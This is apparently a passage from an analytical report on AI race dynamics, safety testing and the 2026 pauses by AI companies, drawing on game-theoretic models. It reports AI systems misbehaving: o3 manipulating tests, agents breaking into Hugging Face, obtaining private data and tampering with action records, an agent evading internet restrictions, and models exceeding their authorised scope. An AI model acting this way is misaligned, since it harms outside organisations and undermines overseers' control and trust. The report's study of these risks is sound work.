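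Some of the most demanding tests had also fallen behind new models. Testers can check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by training a copy of it on specialised data and measuring how much it improves. This takes experts, custom datasets and computing power. OpenAI had committed to such tests, but the newspaper reported that the company had run them only on older, less capable models. The safety report for o3-mini, for example, included such a result only for the older GPT-4o.

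Testers also sometimes evaluated a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the final model may behave differently. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

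That reply is partly convincing. A computer can put thousands of known questions to a model overnight, and tests written for one model are often useful for the next. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change, since the six months could refer to the company's whole testing effort, while the few days could refer to the access that some individual testers had. But automated tests are much less useful for finding problems that nobody has thought of.

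METR, which tests models for OpenAI before release, had little time to test o3 and o4-mini compared with o1, according to a summary of TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest models*. It still found that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. METR expected that the models would have performed better with more work, so its results may have understated their abilities.

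Nobody has reported that o3 caused a catastrophe, which fits the view that rushing weaker models does limited direct harm. But o3 is only one model, and its testers worried mainly about biological and cyber misuse. A company that cuts tests for those dangers today may avoid harm for several releases in a row through luck.

### Seventeen new leaders in 28 months

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median leader held the top score for about seven weeks.

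A company that tested every model for six months before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, could expect three or four new leaders to appear during testing. Its model might look out of date by the time customers could use it. This gives companies a strong commercial reason to shorten tests, although frequent releases don't prove that any particular company has done so.

The count overstates how intense competition between companies is, because it tracks models. It recorded a change of leader in December 2024 when OpenAI's o1 replaced OpenAI's o1-mini. Together the two models led for 194 days. The index also counts any increase in the top score, however small. Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3 points of GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026. A slightly higher score would have made it the eighteenth new leader, even though each model's margin of uncertainty spans more than ten points.

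The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests two ways to read the chart. GPT-4 may have been an outlier that rivals took unusually long to match, or competition may have become much fiercer since, with smaller and more frequent improvements. Both could be true. Smaller improvements make shorter tests easier to justify, because a model only slightly better than the last is less likely to have a dangerous new ability. But the improvements add up, and a company that tests each model only briefly could get used to short tests before it builds a model that needs a long one.

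### A small direct effect and a larger indirect one

Suppose, using invented numbers, that automated research is 24 months away and that each month until then carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. The critical period then lasts six months, with a 3% chance each month. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for all 30 months is 0.999^24 × 0.97^6, or about 81%, so the total risk is about 19%.

| What haste does | Monthly risk before automated research | Monthly risk in the critical period | Total risk | Increase in percentage points |
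|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 3% | 18.7% | None |
| Doubles the early risk | 0.2% | 3% | 20.6% | 1.9 |
| Doubles the later risk | 0.1% | 6% | 32.6% | 14.0 |
| Raises only the later risk, by a third | 0.1% | 4% | 23.6% | 4.9 |
| Doubles the early risk and raises the later risk by a third | 0.2% | 4% | 25.4% | 6.7 |

Doubling the early risk raises the chance of a catastrophe in the first 24 months by about 2.3 percentage points, from 2.4% to 4.7%. The total risk rises by slightly less, 1.9 points, because in some of those cases a catastrophe would have happened later anyway. Doubling the later risk adds 14 points. The critical period is also much shorter, so a month of haste during it does about 30 times as much harm as a month before it. The weak form of the thesis is clearly true on these numbers.

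The strong form can still be false, because early haste may also raise the risk later. If two years of early haste raised the monthly risk in the critical period by a third, from 3% to 4%, this would add 4.9 percentage points to the total risk, about two and a half times the direct effect. The indirect effect exceeds the direct one once the monthly risk rises by about 13%, to 3.4%. Early haste could instead lower the later risk, and a reduction of about 13%, to 2.6% a month, would cancel out its direct harm.

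In the table, haste doesn't change the length of either period. But if companies moved twice as fast and reached automated research in 12 months, a monthly risk of 0.2% would add up to the same 2.4% as before. An unchanged total makes sense for a danger that comes with each new model, such as the chance that its training went wrong. It makes less sense for a danger that depends on how long something lasts, such as the chance that a criminal misuses a model already on sale. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the first kind a step risk and the second a state risk. Moving faster can reduce state risks, because people spend less time exposed to them, but it leaves less time to prepare for the next step.

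Nobody has measured how early haste affects the later risk, and the one-third figure is only an illustration. But 13% is a low threshold, and early haste could exceed it in several ways.

### Rivals match each other's shortcuts

When one company cuts its safety testing to launch sooner, the others come under pressure to do the same. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, explain that all the companies can end up investing less in safety than they would like while their relative positions stay about the same. If each of three companies cuts a month of tests, each launches a month earlier and none gains a lead. They would then enter the critical period having done less testing, with no extra time to make up for it.

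Drug companies also compete to bring products to market, but they rarely race like this. Grey and Segerie attribute the difference to regulators who reject drugs that haven't been extensively tested, to expensive lawsuits when a drug causes harm, and to doctors and patients who prefer medicines with a proven record. Customers find it much harder to judge whether an AI model is safe than whether a drug is. Institutions like those in medicine take years to build, so the AI industry could still lack them when automated research begins.

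Faster releases can also shrink a company's lead, since competitors can train on the outputs of each new model. A company that held back its best model would give competitors less to train on, but it would also earn less and learn less from users.

Early success could attract more competitors, too. A product that makes billions of dollars shows investors and governments that AI is worth paying for, and some of them will fund new companies. Ten companies would find it harder than three to agree on a pause in the critical period. It's difficult to know how much of the added competition would come from haste, since a careful company with a popular product would also attract competitors.

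### Money, security and habits

A company that borrows heavily to build data centres has to keep earning enough to make its loan payments. If those payments were $5 billion a month (an invented figure), a two-month pause that stopped all its sales would leave the company $10 billion short. A pause that stopped only the training of more capable models would cost much less, because customers could keep using the existing ones. But investors may have lent the money because they expected better models, so they could object to either kind of pause. Grey and Segerie observe that public companies under pressure to show progress every quarter have little room for safety work that takes months or years.

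Investment could also make a company safer, because a profitable company can afford a larger safety team and more computing power for experiments. The problem is mainly spending that pays off only if the company never slows down.

Security may be the clearest case of early racing doing harm later, because weak security can take longer to fix than the critical period lasts. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes a five-level security scale. A company at level 5 can defend itself against top-priority operations by well-resourced states. The paper reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and that reaching level 4 or 5 is a substantial challenge that a quick fix over a few months is unlikely to meet.

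A company that neglects security for two years can't simply make up for it in a six-month critical period. By then it might also depend on its AI systems to run its security. A theft before the critical period is also hard to undo, because the company can't take back a copied model. Companies may have improved their security since 2025, though, which would leave them less to catch up on.

The effect of habits is harder to judge. The people who decide how to test chatbots today will probably also decide how to test automated researchers, and they will probably start from the same procedures. If those procedures are rushed or badly understood, staff may not have time to replace them. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025 that details of safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". OpenAI pointed the newsletter to its updated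 Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities.

One former employee's account is weak evidence about a whole company, but the problem it describes would be serious in the critical period, because staff who didn't know what the company had promised couldn't tell whether it was breaking its promises. The question of whether a company is keeping its promises has already come up with OpenAI. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that some experts thought OpenAI's policy might have required it to pause the models behind the Hugging Face break-in.

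People can change their habits when they become frightened. A company that tests a chatbot for three days might test an automated researcher for three months. If companies reliably did this, we could infer little about the later period from short tests today. But they would have to recognise in time that the new system was different, and if improvements are small and frequent, there may be no obvious moment to change the procedure.

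### Less time for laws and agreements

Some of the work that would make automated research safer has little to do with machine learning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of an agreement between the United States and China that removes the loser's incentive to start a preventive war. Better AI models could help negotiators in small ways, but they couldn't make either government trust the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point out that democracies should ideally debate new laws at length, and that companies in a race keep their research secret, which leaves the public with less to debate.

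Grey and Segerie describe a related difficulty, the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still change its direction but don't know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is difficult and expensive. In between, there may be a period when people know enough to act and still can. Faster development could shorten that period, especially if governments need a serious incident before they act.

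The argument that delay helps governments is stronger once officials have started work on specific rules and need time to finish them. If nobody in politics is paying attention, an extra year might pass without a law.

### Does alignment research depend on more capable models?

Most of the indirect effects so far are reasons against early haste. The main argument for it is that alignment researchers need more capable models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI development would slow them down too.

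Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this argument may have some merit but argue that it doesn't justify racing. Suppose a race doubles the speed of AI development. Each generation of models is then replaced by a more capable one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study and use it. They will have done less safety work by the time AI reaches any given level of capability. The argument for racing would hold only if researchers learned nearly everything useful from a model as soon as it appeared.

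This reply covers only a race that speeds up every stage equally. Someone could instead propose hurrying through the weaker models and slowing down when stronger ones arrive. The table below compares these plans using invented numbers, with a month of weaker models producing one unit of safety work and a month of stronger models producing three.

| Plan | Months with weaker models | Months with stronger models | Units of safety work |
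|---|---|---|---|
| Don't race | 24 | 6 | 42 |
| Race throughout | 12 | 3 | 21 |
| Race early, then go at the normal pace | 12 | 6 | 30 |
| Race early, then spend all the time saved with stronger models | 12 | 18 | 66 |

Racing early produces the most safety work, but only if companies later use the time they saved for safety work. In this example, they would have to use at least four of the 12 months to get as much safety work done as if they had never raced. A company with close rivals may not be able to take even four months, and racing early can leave it with close rivals. The extra time also adds risk. At a 3% risk each month, 12 more months would be very dangerous, so this plan only makes sense if the company makes them safer by keeping its models under tight control and not making them more capable.

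Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about testing, using a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, a company is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range of systems it knows how to handle. Safety research extends that range, and tests show when the company is about to go beyond it. The company must then be able to stop. If competition has made that impossible, correctly identifying a dangerous model doesn't help. Racing therefore makes tests less useful, in addition to leaving less time for them.

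### Early warning and time to adapt

People may take AI more seriously when they can see what it does. If a model causes a small accident several years before AI research is automated, governments and companies have time to respond. If the public has seen only weak models by then, the first warning could come too late for them to respond.

In a recent example from software security, defenders appear to have used an early warning about what an AI model could do. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software flaws by itself, and partners in its Project Glasswing were using the model to find and fix them before its public release. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Other causes may have contributed to the increase,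 and disclosing a flaw doesn't mean that everyone has fixed it.

This example gives only limited support for building capable models early. The partners benefited because Anthropic gave them the model before criminals could buy it. If Anthropic had rushed the launch to beat a competitor, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time. The example therefore supports a slow, staged release more than a fast one.

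Warnings can also make a race worse. The same demonstration may convince one official that AI is dangerous and another that their country needs it first. It's hard to predict which reaction will prevail, so the chance of useful warnings is by itself a poor reason to speed up.

### The overhang argument and OpenAI's data centres

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that many people at the company thought the safest path was for very advanced AI to arrive soon (short timelines) and then improve gradually (a slow takeoff). It argued that an earlier arrival would leave less of a compute overhang, meaning fewer spare chips that developers could use to make a sudden jump. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn how to make AI safe and to adapt to it. OpenAI also thought that companies and governments could coordinate more easily if AI came sooner.

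The argument can work even if nobody deliberately slows down. Suppose a burst of progress gives the world next year's models today, but chip factories and investment grow at their usual rate. Progress might then slow as companies run short of computing power. People would have one year less with weaker models but might have an extra half year with stronger ones.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how much more useful the later time is. In the earlier calculation where AI could speed up 80% of safety work, a month in the critical period produced 2.6 times as much of that work as a month today. The trade would be worthwhile in that case, because half a year would be worth 1.3 years of today's time. When people had to check the work, a month produced only about 1.5 times as much, so half a year would be worth only nine months and the trade would be a loss. If less than half of the lost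 time came back, the trade could be a loss even in the first case.

How much of the time lost by racing today comes back later depends on why progress was slow. Finding an obvious improvement that people have overlooked mostly brings forward progress that would probably have happened soon anyway. An advance that attracts new investment or makes other discoveries easier could speed up everything after it, and then none of the time would come back.

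The argument had a weakness even in 2023. The largest training runs then cost tens of millions of dollars, while the biggest technology companies were worth around a trillion. If someone had discovered how to build very advanced AI that year, companies could have multiplied their spending on chips many times over. Chip factories would have limited the pace, but would still have left a lot of room for fast growth.

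OpenAI's later investments weakened the argument further. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a plan with SoftBank, Oracle and others to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. A company that hurries because chips are scarce has a good reason not to make them plentiful, since more computing power could make a takeoff faster. OpenAI was trying to shorten timelines and increase the supply of computing power at the same time.

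Chips can form an overhang even if they are all in use, because a company can move them from serving customers to running its automated researchers. The more data centres it has built to sell AI, the more research it could suddenly do once AI was good enough to do it.

The overhang argument also gives companies little reason to shorten testing. A company that tests a finished model for three more months can still use most of its chips during that time to serve customers or train the next model. Unused computing power builds up mainly when a rule stops large training runs altogether.

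### Can a company keep an early lead?

The last possible benefit of early speed is a larger lead, which a careful company could later use for safety work. The closest thing to a test of this is GPT-4, which was the highest-scoring public model for 352 days, much longer than any model since. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. OpenAI has led again several times, but it couldn't have kept that early lead for use during automated research.

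This is one case, and Epoch AI's index covers only models that outsiders can test, so OpenAI's internal lead may have been longer. A lead gained just before automated research begins would also be more likely to last, because a company whose AI systems are better at research could move further ahead. But a company that expects this has a reason to hurry most just before automated research begins, when hurrying is most dangerous.

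National leads have been more stable. Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. An American government could therefore argue that moving fast early preserves a lead that all its companies can use together.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing now to secure a lead would give the United States more time for safety later, because one country's decision to race makes its rival more likely to race too. They describe the choice as a game in which each side gets 3 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 points and the other gets none. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so the danger of a shared race isn't enough to prevent one. Their argument depends on countries being able to influence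 each other's choices. If they can, racing now could give China a reason to speed up, and the United States might have less time for safety when it needed it.

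## Do developers cut safety more as a race tightens?

In that game, each country either races or doesn't. AI developers can choose how much safety work to give up, and their choice may depend on how close their nearest rival is. Several mathematical models describe this choice. The events of 2026 give a rough test of these models, because two leading developers had serious accidents while competing with each other.

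### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

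Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, no matter which team causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so a team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0 and considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake, the second team has to choose a safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, overtaking gives the second team a chance of success of almost s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e) to it, because the leader succeeds with probability s. The two options are equally good when

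s = Δ / e

The leader cuts its safety level to Δ / e, where Δ is its lead, because if it were any safer, the second team would overtake it. If Δ is larger than e, the leader can be completely safe.

When enmity (e) is 1, a leader with a lead of 0.5 runs a 50% risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 90%. With half as much enmity, a lead of 0.5 reduces the risk to zero, but a lead of 0.1 still leaves an 80% risk.

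Suppose, for example, that complete safety would take ten months of work and the leader is two months ahead, so Δ is 0.2. If e is 0.5, the leader spends four months on safety and its rival spends two. The leader can spend more than its two-month lead because the rival doesn't want to drop all its precautions either. Even so, the risk of disaster is 60%. Nobody knows the real value of e, or how much risk a month of safety work removes, so the 60% figure means little. The useful result is that a smaller gap leads to less safety work.

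In this model, teams are usually less careful when they know more about each other. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with µ set to 2, which means that dropping every precaution helps a team as much as a gain in capability equal to half the full range.

| Number of teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if all teams know everyone's |
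|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting its precautions would change the result, and if it was going to win anyway, it would take on the extra risk for no benefit. If it can see a close rival, it knows exactly how much safety it has to give up to win. However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when both µ and enmity are low.

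In the model, a disaster harms the losers too, because every team gets 0. But when e is 1, losing is equally bad, so fear of a disaster gives the second team no reason to hold back. The model also has each team choose only once, so no team can notice a rival cutting corners and respond, or learn from a small accident before a large one.

### Near and distant finishes

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models the race as a series of rounds. Developers earn some money in each round, and the first to complete all the rounds wins a much larger prize. A careful developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed. A careless one moves *v* times as fast but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more.

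When the end of the race is near, the prize is worth far more than the money earned along the way. If carelessness makes a developer v times as fast, careful development is then better for everyone when the risk of disaster from carelessness is above 1 − 1/v. But developers tend to copy the careful strategy only when that risk is above 1 − 1/(3v). For v = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk is between these thresholds, developers become careless even though they would all do better by being careful.

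In this example, a careless developer has a 60% chance of losing what it wins, and money earned along the way is ignored. Two careful developers share the prize and get 0.5 each. If one becomes careless, it wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, which is worth 1.5 prizes in the model. With a 40% chance of keeping them, its expected payoff is 0.6, and its careful rival gets nothing. The rival then becomes careless too, and each gets 0.3. Adding a strategy that starts out careful and then copies its opponent doesn't change this outcome. More competitors make the outcome worse, because at least one of them is more likely to be careless.

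Speed matters less when the finish is far away, because developers earn most of their money along the way. Careful strategies then take over at the same 60% risk. Han and colleagues also find that developers can be too careful when the finish is distant and the risk of disaster is low.

The model supports the worry that companies will cut more safety work as automated research approaches, even if the gaps between them stay the same. But a company's behaviour depends on when it expects the race to end, so leaders who already believe the decisive months are close have the same reason to hurry now. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that companies will be reckless only once automated research has begun.

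In the main version of the model, a disaster harms only the careless developer, which would be a strange assumption for an AI takeover. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which all the racers share the harm. The results stayed the same when the finish was near, but carelessness became more attractive when it was distant, because the careless developer no longer bore all the harm.

### Economists on effort when rivals are level

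In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Christopher Harris and John Vickers model a patent race and show that the leader works harder than the follower, and that both work harder as the gap between them narrows. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* similarly finds that firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and that if one gets far enough ahead, the others drop out. But when firms see each other's progress only after a delay, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. An AI company that keeps its best model internal creates this kind of delay, so its rivals may have a reason to stay in a race they would otherwise have left.

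In an earlier model, by contrast, the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and competition affects it only in the first stage, if at all (Harris and Vickers, 1985, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*). If AI development worked like this, racing would do its damage early, and the winner could take its time later. That seems unlikely, because the developer with the highest score on Epoch AI's index has changed so often since 2024. The 1987 model, in which progress is uncertain and a follower can still win, is probably a better guide.

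These models describe effort, and none of them includes a disaster. A company can increase its effort by buying more chips or hiring more people, without cancelling any safety tests. More effort reduces safety only when both draw on the same scarce resource, such as senior researchers' attention or the weeks before a launch.

### When a disaster would ruin both companies

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why two companies that both want to stop might fail to do so.

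In the model, each company's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's. Progress at the frontier also risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Each company can stop at any time but can never start again.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of progress raises a company's profits by 5%, and a month of progress by its rival lowers them by 4%. If both keep going, profits grow by about 1% a month. The monthly risk of disaster starts near zero and rises as the technology advances. The companies would do best to stop together when the risk reaches 1%. But if one stops then, its rival can still gain 5% a month, so the rival continues until the risk reaches 5%. Knowing this, both keep going until the monthly risk is five times the level at which they should have stopped, even though each can see everything the other does.

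Beyond that point, stopping can work, because each company knows that if it stops, its rival will want to stop too once it finds out. This requires news to travel quickly and each company to trust the other to respond sensibly. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium in the model ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the companies may either stop at once or race until disaster. Faster news can make things worse at first, since each company may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, compares the problem to nuclear arms control, where countries needed ways to verify each other's actions.

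Two months later, the same economists changed an important assumption by letting companies pause and resume (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*). In their model, safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the leading AI is more advanced than that knowledge can handle. The companies race when the risk is low, and may either race or hold back when it is intermediate. When the risk is high, holding back is an equilibrium but racing no longer is.

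Under this kind of restraint, a leader moves a certain distance past the safe level, then pauses until either safety knowledge or the follower catches up. The follower keeps racing until it draws level. Once the two are level and safety knowledge has caught up, both advance only as fast as safety knowledge grows. The ability to resume helps sustain this restraint, because each company knows that if it breaks away, the other can start racing again. Faster progress on safety and more patient companies also make restraint easier.

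Restraint is harder if companies can hide what they have built. When rivals can see a new capability only after a delay, a company that stops holding back can build a larger lead before they respond. In the critical period, most of the important work would happen inside companies, so concealment could be a serious problem just when restraint was most valuable.

The finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information makes a race more dangerous seems to contradict this, but in their model teams choose once and can't respond to each other. A team can therefore use information only to learn how much safety it must give up. In the newer models, a company can also use it to see whether its rivals are matching its restraint. Real companies can usually respond to each other, but the older result could still apply to a decision that nobody can take back, such as a handoff.

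Both newer models assume that the companies know how large the risk is. A company whose leaders believed the monthly risk was 0.1% would keep racing even if the true risk were 5%, and misaligned AI systems could make the risk look smaller than it is. On the other hand, the companies in these models care only about profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that restraint would be easier if companies also cared about the harm to everyone else.

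### What the companies stopped in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Chan and colleagues add that the agents obtained private information and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

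Clark describes an earlier sign of trouble, from a timeline that OpenAI staff gave at a security conference. Agents had been leaving each other messages in a system for storing software, and they overloaded it and caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the stolen credentials, deleted the messages and fixed the security flaw. The agents later attacked the company's own infrastructure.

Clark also reports a claim by Zvi Mowshowitz that OpenAI continued to train the same model instead of reverting to a version from before the attacks. Clark, who works at Anthropic, a direct competitor, says he has no inside information and that OpenAI should clarify what it did. Even without Mowshowitz's claim, the timeline suggests that the outage led to a repair and the break-in at another company led to a pause.

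That pause, and the others that followed, differed in what they stopped.

| Announced or reported in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment, for two weeks | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during tests |
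| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent in training had got past its internet restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests |

TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) says OpenAI used the August pause to strengthen and test its research environments. OpenAI then resumed some work under stronger controls and kept other work paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success, stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

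The reasons for OpenAI's September pause are less clear. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) links it to a 20 September incident in which an agent evaded a filter and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. The news about GPT-6.1 Astra is second-hand, because it comes from Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

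All of these problems arose during training, testing or other internal use, either before customers received the models or in settings customers never see. A rule that covered only public releases would have applied too late to prevent any of them.

The pauses seem to conflict with the simplest reading of the race models. The leading American companies were at most about two months apart in early 2026, so a company that matched its precautions to its lead should have been very reluctant to stop. One explanation is that the models leave out accidents that a company survives. A break-in at another company can drive away a developer's customers and bring in regulators, which gives the developer a selfish reason to stop and fix the problem. It can also persuade the developer's leaders that the risk is higher than they thought, and in the model that allows companies to resume, higher risk makes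 restraint more likely.

Another explanation is that the pauses caused little delay. A company that stopped all work for two weeks while its rival continued would lose about a quarter of a two-month lead. But OpenAI stopped only part of its work, and it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it ended the hold on its largest training run. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that a few days later OpenAI revealed a mathematical proof by an unreleased model more powerful than Astra.

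### Calls for restraint and reasons to keep going

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had a shared set of safety requirements, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

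Much of Pachocki's concern is about monitoring. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. This makes it harder to keep the reasoning free from training pressure. Newer models can also do more without writing down any reasoning. Pachocki expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress more and more. If companies accept that limit, they will sometimes have to stop because they can't tell whether a model is safe, even if they haven't caught it doing anything wrong.

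The essay also shows how hard it is for one company to act on this view. Pachocki says OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because the company believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that he isn't saying a great acceleration is the right choice for the whole research community. This is the position of the two companies in *Racing to Ruin*, which keep going even though both would prefer to stop.

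Pachocki says defenders may need stronger models to protect computer systems against other people's AI. This reason to keep building them has nothing to do with profits, and it could justify some fast development even if every company were well-meaning. But he warns against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) followed on 12 September. Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as a call to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Its three steps were outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support.

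Promising to admit evaluators commits both companies to more openness but doesn't oblige either to slow down. It could still help, because hidden internal progress is one of the main obstacles to restraint in the newer models. If evaluators could see what each company was running, it would be harder for either to pull ahead unnoticed. For this to work, the evaluators would have to share enough of what they saw with the other company, which conflicts with each company's wish to keep its methods secret.

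OpenAI also said that it would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. Critics had reasons to doubt such statements. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted by Axios, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, said he was leaving because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. One resignation is weak evidence of what a company will do, but Coxon's statement is more credible than an essay because he was giving up a job over it.

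Anthropic had weakened its own commitment in February, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

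This is close to the rule s = Δ / e, in which a leader's lead limits how much safety it can choose. The argument for the policy is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one set the pace. But if the leading companies are nearly level and all follow the same policy, none of them has to stop. Anthropic did pause some of its training a few months later, so the policy is better evidence of what it is willing to promise than of everything it will do.

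The US government was more strongly opposed to pausing. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, according to Axios. He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, this puts enmity close to 1. Bessent also treats China as a rival that will never stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, both sides race until disaster when each is sure enough that the other will never stop.

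Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) dispute that view of China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They also note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that people often misjudge what it can do. Bessent could therefore be wrong about China, and neither government would have an easy way to show it.

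### Why a pause of weeks doesn't predict a pause of months

Suppose a company suspects that its newest model is misaligned. It values winning the race at 1, losing at 0.5 and a disaster at 0 (all the numbers in this example are invented). If the model is misaligned and the company continues, there is a 50% chance of disaster. Any pause would fix the problem, but a two-week pause carries a 5% chance of losing the race and a three-month pause a 40% chance.

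The two-week pause leaves the company worse off by 0.025 on average, so it is worthwhile if the model has more than a 5% chance of being misaligned. The three-month pause leaves it worse off by 0.2 and is worthwhile only if that chance is above 40%. If the company thought losing was as bad as a disaster, the thresholds would be 10% and 80%. Someone who thinks the chance is 20% could therefore sincerely support a two-week pause and oppose a three-month one. If all its rivals paused too, the company would lose nothing by pausing, so even a small chance of misalignment would justify it.

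The committee in *AI 2027* had to vote on circumstantial evidence that a model was hiding its goals. The companies had stronger evidence in the summer of 2026. Another company had already reported the break-in, so nobody had to argue about whether OpenAI's agents had done something wrong. OpenAI also had definite problems to fix in its research environments, so it could tell roughly when to resume. When developers only suspect that a model is hiding its goals, they may have neither an undisputed incident nor a clear point at which to resume.

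The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest real case, since OpenAI reportedly acted on its own tests. But the model's failure to stay within its scope was visible to testers, and the report covered only its public release. Whether OpenAI also restricted the model internally matters more for the risk of takeover.

It is also hard to tell how much each company's restraint depended on restraint by the others. OpenAI's August pause came before the September essays, so it didn't need a public call from its rivals. But Anthropic was cutting back some of its training that summer after its own accidents, so OpenAI had less to lose by pausing. No leading company is yet known to have stopped most of its research for months while a close rival carried on.

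METR's November assessment of Anthropic suggests that the pauses had changed little by then. The company had paused some of its training for several weeks that summer but still sped up over the year as a whole. Most of the months METR measured came before the September essays, so its figures can't show whether the essays had any effect.

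## Can slowing down be left until AI automates research?

Even if haste does most of its harm during automated research, a government can wait until then to slow development only if someone has already made a slowdown possible. Preparation therefore has to start earlier, even if developers keep today's pace for now. Carlsmith (2026), a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, calls this preparation "building the brakes".

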